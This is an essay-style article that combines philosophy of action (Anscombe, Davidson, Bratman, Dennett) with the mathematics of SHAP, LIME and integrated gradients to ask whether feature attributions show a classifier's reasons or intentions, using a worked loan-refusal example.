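# Whether explanations of an AI system's decisions show its reasons or intentions

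## Causes, reasons, intentions and motives

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that builds tools for showing how an AI system arrived at an output. The system might be a program that scores loan applications, or a language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text and then answers questions and carries out tasks in words. Most of these tools give partial explanations, which are true statements about one factor or step that led to the output. A reader who learns that a certain number made the difference in a decision may go further and conclude that the system cared about the number, or was trying to achieve something. Whether a partial explanation can ever support such a conclusion depends partly on the software and partly on what it is to act for a reason or with an intention. Philosophers of action have debated reasons and intentions especially actively since the 1950s,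 and most of the useful distinctions come from their work.

### One loan, four answers

Suppose a lender turns down a woman's application for a loan. A program scored her form, the score came out below the cut-off, and a letter went out. She telephones to ask why, and over an afternoon she gets four answers from four people:

- The income figure on her form was low, and it moved her score below the cut-off.
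- A low income is a ground for refusing a loan, because it makes repayment less likely.
- The lender meant to cut its risk.
- The lender wanted to please its investors.

All four can be true at once. The low income figure is a cause, because a higher figure on the form would have raised the score if everything else had stayed the same. It would still have been a cause if it had been a typing error. Her low income is a reason for refusal because it bears on whether turning her down was right, however the program works. If the program had ignored her income and marked her down for her postcode, her low income would still have been a ground for refusal, but it would have had no effect on the decision.

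An intention is a commitment to bring something about that guides what the agent does next. The people who run the lender intend to make fewer bad loans, and this shows in where they set the cut-off and what they do if losses rise anyway. A motive is the further want or concern that an intention serves. Another lender might use the same cut-off and send the same letter with the same intention, but have a different motive because its owner nearly went bankrupt last year.

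The intention and the motive in this example are the lender's. Neither implies that the scoring program meant or wanted anything, though it is easy to say that "the system wanted to avoid risk".

### Reasons why and reasons for which

"Reason" is the most ambiguous of the four words, because people use it in at least three senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes them by the question each one answers. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not it motivated anyone. A motivating reason is a consideration that the agent saw as favouring the act and acted on. An explanatory reason is any fact that explains why something happened, whether or not anyone acted on it.

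Suppose a government taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it and may also be the government's motivating reason. But if some ministers own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, and they introduced the tax because of those shares, then reducing child obesity is still a normative reason for the tax, even though it played no part in the decision.

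Othello's case shows the difference between motivating and explanatory reasons. He kills Desdemona because he believes, wrongly, that she has been unfaithful. No normative reason favours the killing. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, since that is the consideration he acts on. The killing is explained by the fact that he believes she was unfaithful, which is a fact about him and not about her. His jealousy also explains it, but he does not treat his jealousy as a point in favour of murder. The entry likewise does not count goals, desires and motives as motivating reasons, because they move people but are not considerations that people weigh. In the loan case, then, cutting risk is the lender's intention, and its motivating reason would be something like "people on low incomes default more often". An explanation that cites a consideration the agent itself acted on is a reason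 explanation.

Philosophers disagree about whether motivating reasons are states of mind or what those states are about. Jonathan Dancy, whose argument the entry sets out, holds that they cannot be states of mind, because people sometimes act for good reasons, good reasons are facts such as "it is raining", and a mental state is not a fact of that kind. If he is right, finding the state inside an agent that produced an action is not enough to find the agent's reason. One would also have to know what the state was about, and that the agent took that to favour the action.

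In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Sandis (2021) imagines missing a lecture because he overslept. The oversleeping is a reason why he was absent, but not a reason for which he missed the lecture, since he never considered it and decided to stay away because of it. If he later goes to his doctor because he keeps oversleeping, he is acting on the same sort of fact. According to Sandis, a robot's programming and surroundings explain why it behaved as it did, but leave open whether it acted on any consideration. Similarly, the low figure on the loan form helps explain the system's decision, but has not yet been shown to be a reason for which the system made it.

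### Anscombe's question

In *Intention*, which set up much of the modern debate, Anscombe (1957) gives a test for which events can be explained by reasons. An action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense in which an answer gives a reason for acting. The restriction to this sense matters because one can ask "why?" about anything. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" answers a "why?" question but doesn't give a reason for knocking over the cup.

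So the test is only as good as the account of when the question fails to apply. In *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, Singh identifies three such circumstances in Anscombe's text. The first is ignorance. A man sprays his lawn with what he takes to be weed killer, a neighbour asks why he is spraying grass killer, and he says "This is grass killer!?" He was spraying the lawn intentionally, but he was not intentionally spraying grass killer on it. The second is involuntary movement, such as the jerk a body gives on the edge of sleep. The third is when the answer offers only evidence or a cause. Someone who explains "I will go for a run" by citing signs that he will probably do so has made a prediction and has not yet expressed an intention. The question still applies when the answer is "No particular reason", just as "none" is a proper answer to how much money is in someone's pocket, because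 people often do things intentionally for no reason.

The lawn example also shows that whether an act is intentional depends on how one describes it. The lender intentionally refuses applicants who score below the cut-off. If that cut-off excludes most of one neighbourhood without anyone at the firm noticing, the firm does not intentionally refuse the neighbourhood. If somebody has noticed and carries on, opinions differ on whether the firm does so intentionally. Anscombe discusses a man who pumps water into a house, knowing that it is poisoned, and says he did not care about that because he was only doing his job. On her account, his answer falls outside the range that marks an action as intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) uses a version of this case and says that the pumper poisons the household intentionally, although he did not intend to.

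Anscombe treats motive as a wider notion than intention. A motive may concern something past, as revenge does, or a future end, or it may cast an action in a certain light, as when someone helps out of friendship. She holds that none of these motives is a cause. Singh reads her as holding that reasons in general are not causes either. Saying that love of truth made a man speak up interprets his action by showing what sense it made to him, and a list of what went on in his head beforehand could not replace that interpretation.

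### Davidson's reply, and his climber

Donald Davidson thought this left out the word "because". In a 1963 paper, the first in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), he defines a "primary reason" as a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind (wanting, valuing, feeling bound) together with a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping it will do so. This attitude and belief make flipping the switch reasonable from his point of view. They don't do the same for alerting a prowler outside, which he also did in the same movement.

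Davidson's central argument is that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, yet not do it for that reason. The ministers with shares know that the tax will reduce obesity, and they pass it, but not for that reason. Both that reason and their actual one make sense of the act, so making sense of the act cannot show which one they acted on. Davidson's answer is that they acted on the reason that caused the action.

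Davidson's view that a reason explanation must include causal information seems right as far as it goes. An explanation that gives good grounds for an output may justify the output but have nothing to do with how it came about. In that case, on Davidson's view, it does not explain the output by giving the system's reasons.

It is not enough, though, and Davidson himself gave a counterexample in a 1973 paper. A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. The wish and the knowledge so unnerve him that his grip loosens, and the other man falls. The climber never chose to let go, and he did not do it intentionally.

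The climber had a desire and a matching belief, and together they would make dropping his partner reasonable, though only in the sense that it served the desire. They also caused the fall, because without them his hands would have held. An investigator could establish all this correctly and still be wrong to conclude that the climber dropped his partner on purpose. Philosophers call the way his desire led to the fall a deviant causal chain.

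The obvious repairs have problems. Davidson considers an example from Daniel Bennett in which a man tries to shoot someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. David Armstrong had proposed that events must roughly follow the course the agent had reasoned out, which would handle this case. The climber's case is harder because the causal chain goes wrong inside him, before he loosens his hold. Requiring that his wish and belief first produce a further wish to loosen his hold does not help, because nerves could be how they produced that wish or how that wish produced the loosening. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action if they are to be the reasons for it.

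Singh reports that Anscombe thought the problem fatal to causal theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention, some philosophers hope instead to explain the right kind of causing as guidance, a form of control that also occurs outside intentional action. In the entry's example, a man intends to shake as a signal to a confederate and is so nervous about it that he shakes. On the guidance view, his shaking isn't intentional because he doesn't guide it. A deliberate signal would stop once the confederate had nodded and get bigger if the confederate was looking the other way, while a nervous tremor would do neither. No definition based on guidance is accepted by everyone. It is still the most promising reply for anyone examining a machine, because it suggests a test, which is to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour adjusts to reach the same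 result.

### What an intention does

Davidson at first thought that talk of intentions redescribed actions in terms of wants and beliefs, and did not refer to a separate state. He later gave up this view because a person can intend to build a squirrel house but never start, and then there is an intention but no action to redescribe.

Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention*, goes further and rejects the reduction of intention to desires and beliefs altogether. Human beings, he argues, are planning creatures who settle in advance on what to do. The theory of intention that Michael Bratman published in 1987 describes the work that this settling does. Take a woman who intends to fly to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Her intention does three jobs:

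- It settles deliberation. She has stopped weighing whether to go, and she will not reopen the matter without some cause.
- It constrains her later plans. A dinner across town at eight on Sunday is no longer an option she can sensibly consider.
- It prompts reasoning about means. She now has to work out how to get to the airport.

A desire does none of this reliably. She can rationally want both to fly on Sunday and to stay for the dinner, but it would be irrational to intend both while knowing that she cannot do both. This account also gives the right result for the climber. He wanted the weight gone, but he had not decided anything or begun to think about what he would say at the bottom.

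The account works less well for unplanned actions. People wave, scratch and duck intentionally without a plan, and the encyclopedia's entry on intention raises the question of what plans have to do with such cases. If something does all three jobs, that is good evidence of an intention, but if nothing does them in a single quick act, that is only weak evidence against one.

### Dennett's three stances

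Anscombe, Davidson and Bratman all start from human beings, and nobody doubts that human beings have beliefs and wants. Daniel Dennett started from prediction, and he used computers among his examples from early on. Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* summarises Dennett's three "stances", which are strategies for predicting what a thing will do.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from the laws of physics and its material make-up. This works for anything in principle but is seldom practical for complicated things. Someone taking the design stance ignores the material and asks what the parts are for, as a person might use a diagram of a chainsaw to predict what it will do. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent and predicts that it will do what it ought to do, given its beliefs and desires. Dennett's favourite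 example is a chess computer. Tracing its circuits to find its next move would take far too long, and reading the program is not much better. But a decent player can often predict the move by assuming that the computer wants to win and knows the rules and where the pieces stand. Dennett calls anything that is usefully and abundantly predictable in this way an intentional system. An alarm clock does not qualify, because the design stance is enough to predict everything it does.

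One successful prediction establishes very little about intention. Someone who took the intentional stance towards the climber would have correctly predicted that he would let go, but would have been wrong to think he intended to. A follower of Dennett can answer that the definition requires many successful predictions. A man who drops his partner on purpose does not snatch at the rope a moment later, so over enough moments his behaviour would differ from that of a man who let go by accident. That is a fair answer, and it means that the evidence for an intention has to come from a pattern across many decisions. It also makes the loan program look more like the alarm clock than the chess computer. "It wants to avoid defaulters" predicts the refusal well enough, but "it adds up weighted figures and compares the total with a threshold" predicts both the refusal and the borderline cases correctly.

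### The evidence from machines

There are three kinds of evidence about how an AI system produced an output. A feature attribution is a set of numbers that divides a model's output among its input features. For example, it might attribute most of the drop in the woman's score to her low income. A decision trace is a record of the steps, tool calls and messages that led to an output or action. A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes before its answer or action. Any of these explanations is faithful if it correctly describes the process that produced the output.

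Anscombe has an example that helps distinguish decision traces from chains of thought. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he puts in his basket. The two lists may end up identical, but only the shopper's list guides the shopping. If the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the man has bought the wrong thing, whereas if it doesn't match the detective's list, the detective has written the wrong thing. A decision trace is like the detective's list because it records what the system did. A chain of thought looks like the shopper's list, but reading it isn't enough to tell whether it guided the decision.

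Even a perfectly faithful explanation does not solve the climber's problem. His wish and his belief caused the fall, and a report saying so would be correct, but it would not show that he intended to cause it. What more does a correct causal account need before it describes an intention?

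## What a feature attribution says and leaves out

The usual technical answer to "why did the system do that?" is a feature attribution, which divides an output among the input features. SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients are among the best known of many methods. Each can produce true statements about a model, but those statements leave out a good deal, including the rule the model follows.

### How SHAP divides up an output

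SHAP borrows from game theory. The Shapley value, which dates from 1953, shares out what a team earns among its members according to how much each one adds. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat a model's input features as the team and its output as the earnings. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) calls the Shapley value the de facto standard for this kind of work. The calculation has four steps:

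1. Choose a baseline to compare the output with. Lundberg and Lee use the average output over a set of data, but in a small example a single reference applicant will do.
2. Find the model's output for every subset of the features. Features in the subset take the applicant's own values, and the others take baseline values.
3. Pick one feature. For every subset that lacks it, add it and note how much the output changes. This change is the feature's marginal contribution to that subset.
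4. Average the marginal contributions, giving equal weight to every order in which the features could join.

As a formula, the attribution to feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all features, *S* is a subset that lacks *i*, and *f(S)* is the output when only the features in *S* take the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features there are only two orders, so each fraction is one half. The number of subsets doubles with every extra feature, so programs usually have to estimate the values from a sample.

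Lundberg and Lee argue that this is the only formula of its type with three desirable properties. The attributions and the baseline add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves a version of the theorem that also includes a symmetry condition. Anyone who accepts the conditions therefore has to accept the formula. The theorem determines the attributions for a given model, but many models can have the same attributions.

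### Three rules with the same attribution

Suppose a loan program uses two features, low income and high debt, and outputs 1 to refuse a loan and 0 to grant it. The baseline applicant has neither feature.

The applicant has a low income and high debt, and all three models refuse her. Model A refuses only people who have both problems. Model B refuses anyone who has either. Model C adds 0.5 to the score for each problem, for a total of 1 if someone has both.

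Under model A, the baseline output is 0. Adding low income first leaves the output at 0, so income contributes 0. Adding it after high debt takes the output from 0 to 1, so income contributes 1. The attribution to income is the average of the two, 0.5. Under model B, low income contributes 1 if it is added first, because it is enough for a refusal, and 0 if it is added second, because the output is already 1. The average is again 0.5. Under model C, income contributes 0.5 in either order. The same calculation for debt gives 0.5 under each model.

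| Model | Neither | Low income only | High debt only | Both | SHAP value for income | SHAP value for debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

So three lenders could send her the same explanation, and it would be correct each time. But she needs different advice from each lender. If she pays off her debt, model A will approve the loan and model B will still reject it. Model C will halve her score, and whether that is enough depends on the lender's cut-off.

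The three models belong to an infinite family. Let *t* be the output for someone with exactly one of the two problems, and suppose it is the same for either problem. Income then contributes *t* if it joins first and 1 − *t* if it joins second, so the average is 0.5 whatever *t* is. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) gives a similar family with three players, in which every player gets a Shapley value of zero although each pair can be worth any amount.

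A theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1963, and that *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) restates, explains why the features get the same attributions in both models. The Shapley value takes whatever a combination of features adds beyond the effects of its parts and splits it evenly among those features. In model A, the whole effect of 1 belongs to the combination, so each feature gets a half. In model B, each feature has an effect of 1 by itself, and the combination has an effect of −1 because a second problem changes nothing, so each feature gets 1 minus a half, which is also a half.

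*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) generalises model A to any number of features and concludes that Shapley values suit models that simply add things up, like model C, much better than other models. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses the pattern of model B, with two identical AI models in place of the two features, to show that Shapley values cannot detect redundancy. Each AI model gets credit although the other would have been enough on its own.

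One extra number would distinguish the three lenders: the output for both problems, minus the outputs for each problem alone, plus the output for neither. It is 1 for model A, −1 for model B and 0 for model C. This is the two-feature case of an interaction index. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) describes the Shapley interaction index as supplementing Shapley values with information about which features work together. Adding this information is easy for two features, but a form with twenty features has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a person could hardly use a list that long as an explanation.

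### LIME and integrated gradients

LIME comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and it works by imitation. The program makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the original. It then fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few features, and reports the weights. Formally, it picks the simple model *g* that minimises

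$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where the first term measures how badly *g* imitates the real model *f* near the case *x*, and the second penalises complexity.

LIME's results for the three lenders' models depend on which applicants it counts as near. If it counts all four combinations of the two problems equally, and we ignore its complexity penalty, it gives income and debt 0.5 each for every model, as SHAP does. If it almost ignores the distant applicant with neither problem, the weights become 1 and 1 for model A, 0 and 0 for model B, and 0.5 and 0.5 for model C. These weights are a better guide to what one change would achieve, but it would be strange to tell someone whom model B refused for low income and high debt that both have a weight of 0.

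Integrated gradients is a method for neural networks, whose outputs mostly change smoothly as their inputs change. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start at a baseline input, such as an all-black image, and move in a straight line to the real one. At each point on the way they measure how steeply the output rises with each feature (the gradient), and then they add up the results:

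$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here *x'* is the baseline, and *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output at the real input and its output at the baseline, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

The smooth counterpart of model A multiplies the two features, and the counterpart of model B adds them and subtracts their product. For an applicant with both problems, integrated gradients also assigns 0.5 to each feature in both counterparts.

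Integrated gradients doesn't always match the Shapley method. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it stays the smaller one along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley method gives half the credit to each number. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective", and they acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between features or the logic of the network. Other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original claims that the method is unique. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four new sets of conditions that only integrated gradients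 satisfies.

### Compared with whom, and for what

Every attribution by SHAP or integrated gradients depends on its baseline. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with someone who has a good income but high debt. Debt is then the same for both people, so it gets 0 under all three models. Low income now gets the full 1 under model A, but 0 under model B, since the lender would have refused the reference applicant too. The scores changed only because the reference applicant did. The lender could defend either choice of reference applicant, so "your income accounted for half of the refusal" has no definite meaning unless the reference applicant is specified.

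An attribution also leaves out how people use the output. If a debt charity ran model A on the same forms and offered free advice to anyone with an output of 1, the attributions would be identical to the lender's, half to income and half to debt. The lender is protecting its money and the charity is trying to help, but even more precise attributions would not show which organisation had produced them. This leaves open whether such a contribution could still count as the system's reason.

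### From single cases to a policy

Even many correct explanations of single cases may not reveal the lender's policy. Suppose a journalist collects a thousand refusals from people with a low income and high debt. The attributions are all correct, and each gives 0.5 to income and 0.5 to debt, but she still can't tell which of the three models the lender uses.

She would learn more from applicants who have only a low income. With the original baseline, SHAP gives income 0 under model A, 1 under model B and 0.5 under model C. So local attributions can reveal a policy, but only as far as the cases cover the combinations of inputs that matter. A form with thirty yes-or-no questions has more than a billion combinations.

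Ribeiro and colleagues themselves warn that features that matter in one case may not matter in general, and vice versa. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) compare local explanations with Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large or very small scales. Engineers know roughly where Newtonian physics fails, but someone given a simplified model of a loan decision usually doesn't know where that model fails. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that most current methods are at best "locally reliable but globally misleading".

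Practitioners often summarize many cases by averaging the size of each feature's SHAP values, ignoring whether they are positive or negative. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) describes how they then tend to drop features with small averages and concentrate on those with large ones. The averages can help simplify a model, but they are a poor description of a policy, because a feature that counts against every applicant by 0.2 gets the same average as one that counts against half of them by 0.2 and in favour of the other half by 0.2.

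### What an attribution can prove about a model

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) formalized this kind of worry as a theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider somebody who sees only the attribution for one case and wants to know how the model behaves near that case, for example whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the output. The theorem covers any method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity requires that when a model just adds up separate effects, each feature's attribution depends only on its own effect.

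Sensitivity is how often the person reading the attribution detects a certain behaviour when it is present, and specificity is how often she reports that it is absent when it is. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the two can't add up to more than 1. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to beat guessing.

The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with one feature, where completeness makes the attribution equal to the model's output for this applicant minus its average output over the baseline data. Changing the model's outputs for people whose incomes are far from hers changes that average, and therefore her attribution, even though nothing near her has changed. The right distant changes can thus give any local behaviour any attribution. The proof needs a baseline that includes some cases outside the neighbourhood, and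 a type of model flexible enough to combine any local behaviour with simple behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear models aren't, and their attributions do recover the behaviour.

A worst-case theorem may not describe ordinary models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images, and computed attributions for 20 test cases per data set. They used the attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They then checked these predictions by changing the feature and running the model again. Predictions from SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the table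 data sets, but no method did much better than chance on images.

The networks were small and there were only 20 cases, so I conclude only that the failures in the theorem also occur in ordinary trained networks. They also matter in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment, but even a value of zero does not in general imply that.

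Later work covers more methods and models. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it narrows the set of models that could have produced it enough to make that set less complex. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative if we know beforehand only that the model is a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no tests), and gradients are uninformative if we know only that it is a smooth function. They also derive conditions under which explanations become informative, so the result is partly a guide to what else an explainer has to disclose.

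*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two features carry nearly the same information, such as income and home value, no ranking of features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Retraining a model on such data can produce one that works about as well but depends mostly on the other feature. A ranking that correctly describes each model then changes, and one that stays fixed must be wrong about at least one of them. The only way to avoid both problems is to leave the two features unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. A computer check of the proof rules out errors in its logic but can't show that a particular lender's data meet its assumptions.

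### When methods disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same output. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists in technology and finance, and 21 of them (84 per cent) had often come across such disagreements. One interviewee described a loan denial in which one method counted a bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against.

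To measure how much feature attribution methods disagree, Krishna and colleagues applied six of them, including SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, to eight models trained on four data sets. One data set described 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features, and the models predicted whether COMPAS, a program that scores the risk of reoffending, had rated a person high or low risk. When the model was a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for at least some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a set of 1,000 German loan applicants with twenty features. On images, the result depended on what counted as a feature. SHAP and LIME agreed closely when they ranked whole regions of a picture (a rank correlation of 0.90), while integrated gradients and a related method had a correlation of 0.001 when they ranked single pixels.

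They then showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, 20 of whom had used such methods in their work, and asked which they would rely on. Participants who preferred one method often cited its theory or publication date, or said that its answer matched their intuition. That last reason is worrying in a loan office, because an explanation can't do much to correct the people checking a model if they trust it for fitting what they already believed. Of the 14 participants who met disagreements in their daily work, half used personal rules of thumb and 36 per cent described no way of settling them.

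*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that much of the reported disagreement between methods is unsurprising because they compute different quantities. I think that is right. For model B, SHAP can give 0.5 and 0.5 while LIME gives 0 and 0, and both are correct for the quantities they compute. Disagreement points to a fault only when both methods use the same baseline and the same way of filling in missing features. But a customer who receives a single number can't tell which quantity it measures.

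Attributions can differ even when the method is the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to models that make the same predictions and finds that their attributions differ depending on the type of model. Two lenders using different types of model could therefore make the same decision about an applicant and send her different explanations, both correct.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) keeps the model fixed and sorts a continuous feature into bins, much as a lender might replace exact incomes with income bands. At most 5.8 per cent of the predicted classes changed, but in one condition up to 94 per cent of cases had a large change in their SHAP values while the class stayed the same. Binning changed the size of the values more than it changed which feature ranked first, so a lender's letter explaining a decision would be safer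 if it named only the main factor than if it gave percentages.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that attribution methods agree about them. That would spare practitioners some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence of how a model decides. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that two methods can agree without either being faithful to the model. Even two faithful methods can agree without revealing the model's rule, as SHAP and integrated gradients do with the three lenders.

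### Running the model again

A defender of explainable AI can reply that the lender can also test the program directly. SHAP gives the same result for models A, B and C, but if the lender runs the program once more with the woman's debt removed, the output will be 0 under model A, 1 under model B and 0.5 under model C.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach and prove that it works for some tasks, given enough runs. One of their examples is testing whether the ten pixels that make up a watermark affect a model's output. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect an effect more than 90 per cent of the time without ever reporting one that isn't there. A bank can easily run its own program that many times, but a customer who has only the bank's letter can't run it at all. A handful of tests isn't enough in general either, since Günther and colleagues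 show that single counterfactual explanations ("you would have got the loan if your income had been this much higher") are also uninformative about smooth models unless one knows more about them.

The other reply is to use a model that needs no separate explanation. Lundberg and Lee begin their account of SHAP by granting that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". A lender with model A could print on its letters that it refuses people who have both a low income and high debt. Complex models are often more accurate, which is the usual objection to this reply, but they are not always so on data like this. In the experiments by Krishna and colleagues, a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, was as accurate as the neural network on the defendants (84 per cent) and slightly more accurate on the German loan applicants (74 per cent against 70).

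Attributions can still reveal that something is wrong with a model without giving its full rule. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that sorted messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94 per cent accuracy, and found that it relied on words like "Posting", which came from the message headers. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman argues that anyone who proposes a method of explanation should name the task it is meant to help with and show that it could help. Attributions are well suited to finding stray words like "Posting", but running the model again is a better way to advise the woman about her debt.

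Even the complete rule has gaps. It connects entries on a form, but it doesn't show how one change in the applicant's life could affect several entries. If she takes a second job to raise her income, she may also pay down her debt, or she may borrow to buy a car for the commute. The rule also doesn't show how it was chosen. The printed rule would be the same whether a manager chose Model A to cut losses or a training program settled on it after a search through past loans.

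## Whether attributions are the system's reasons

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, observes that people who discuss explainable AI often go from "her low income moved the score" to "the system's reason for refusing her was her low income" without defending the inference. He names two exceptions who do defend it, Zerilli and Baum and colleagues, and argues that they are mistaken. The dispute is about classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories such as "grant" and "refuse". An explanation can be good enough for checking a classifier's decision without giving a reason on which the system acted.

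### The comparison with human officials

Zerilli asks what a person needs to know in order to judge whether an automated decision was justified. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. People judge the decisions of human officials by short explanations of what the officials believed and wanted.
2. A machine that takes over an official's job should meet the same standard, unless some difference between the two matters.
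3. Quite apart from the comparison with humans, a short explanation of this kind is often enough if it also predicts what the decision-maker would do in other cases.
4. Some explanations of classifiers have this form, or something close to it, and do predict.
5. So explanations like these are often enough for judging a classifier's decisions.

To support the first premise, he imagines a town council that bans tall buildings. The council could scan its members' brains in the days before the vote and publish the images. It would be far more useful to note the two or three considerations that influenced the majority, such as a wish to protect the area's recreation grounds and a belief that the ban was needed to do so.

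The second premise rests partly on the job and partly on complexity. Nobody can follow a large neural network or a human brain step by step. Zerilli thinks it makes little sense to demand a full account of the network but accept a few sentences about the brain.

The third premise uses prediction as a check. If an explanation names the factors that produced a decision, someone who knows those factors should be able to predict the same outcome if events were replayed. Zerilli asks that explanations of machines predict no worse than the explanations officials give to the people they decide about, though he grants that it may be impossible to measure how well the officials' explanations predict. He also denies that prediction is enough, because someone could use a perfect copy of a system to predict all its outputs without understanding any of them.

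Zerilli's main example for the fourth premise is a neural network that takes in 80 facts about a prisoner and estimates the risk of reoffending. He treats these facts as the network's beliefs about the prisoner, and the patterns it learned in training as its general beliefs, for example, that prisoners over 21 whose offence scores above 8 on a ten-point scale are high risk. Anyone who knows a few such rules can predict that the network will rate a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender with a category 7 offence as low risk. To show that a few rules can be enough, he cites Dressel and Farid's finding that a real risk tool with 137 variables was predictable from just two, the offender's age and number of previous convictions.

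Following Dennett's intentional stance, Zerilli holds that something in the interpretation of the network plays the role that a belief plays in the interpretation of a person. He doesn't say that the network literally has beliefs, but he doesn't regard the word as a mere metaphor either. His account of the network's desires is weaker. He says its goal is to assign risk scores, and concedes that this comes close to saying that it wants to do what it does.

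### How much of this an attribution can deliver

Zerilli's clearest case is a program that told wolves from huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that it relied on snow in the background, because the wolves in its training pictures usually stood in snow. Zerilli puts this in the form of a belief: snow in an image indicates a wolf, this image has snow, so this is a wolf. Snow isn't a feature of wolves, so the explanation was enough to show that the classification was unjustified.

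The explanation was enough for a person to reject the classification, but not because it attributed a belief to the system. The person only needed to know that snow affected the output, which LIME shows, and that snow is a poor sign of a wolf, which is common knowledge. Zerilli says that brevity and predictive accuracy are what matter, and that an explanation that didn't mention beliefs or desires would serve just as well if it had both. His argument therefore doesn't depend on the claim that the attribution gives the system's reasons.

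Many attributions also fail Zerilli's own test of prediction. SHAP can't distinguish the three lenders' rules, even though they treat an applicant who has only a low income in three different ways, and Bilodeau and colleagues found that predictions from SHAP and integrated gradients were mostly close to guesswork. The rules in the parole example predict much better, but they are if-then statements about which combinations lead to which score, whereas an attribution is a list of numbers about one case. Zerilli allows for such failures, saying that a deeper explanation is necessary when a short one doesn't predict reliably, and that local methods are likely to fall short when many features contribute equally. With these exceptions his argument is sound, but it covers fewer of the explanations people receive than its title suggests.

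An explanation can predict a model's outputs without giving its reasons, as one of Zerilli's examples shows. A parole model takes in criminal history and age but not race, and all three are correlated in the data. Zerilli writes that an explanation citing race would be "in some measure misleading" but still valuable if it predicted the scores. That seems right for a journalist who wants to know how the model treats different groups. But the explanation can't be correct as a report of what the model used, since race was not an input. Davidson's point about the ministers and the sugar tax applies here, that a consideration can fit a decision perfectly without being the reason for it.

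### When the overseer disagrees

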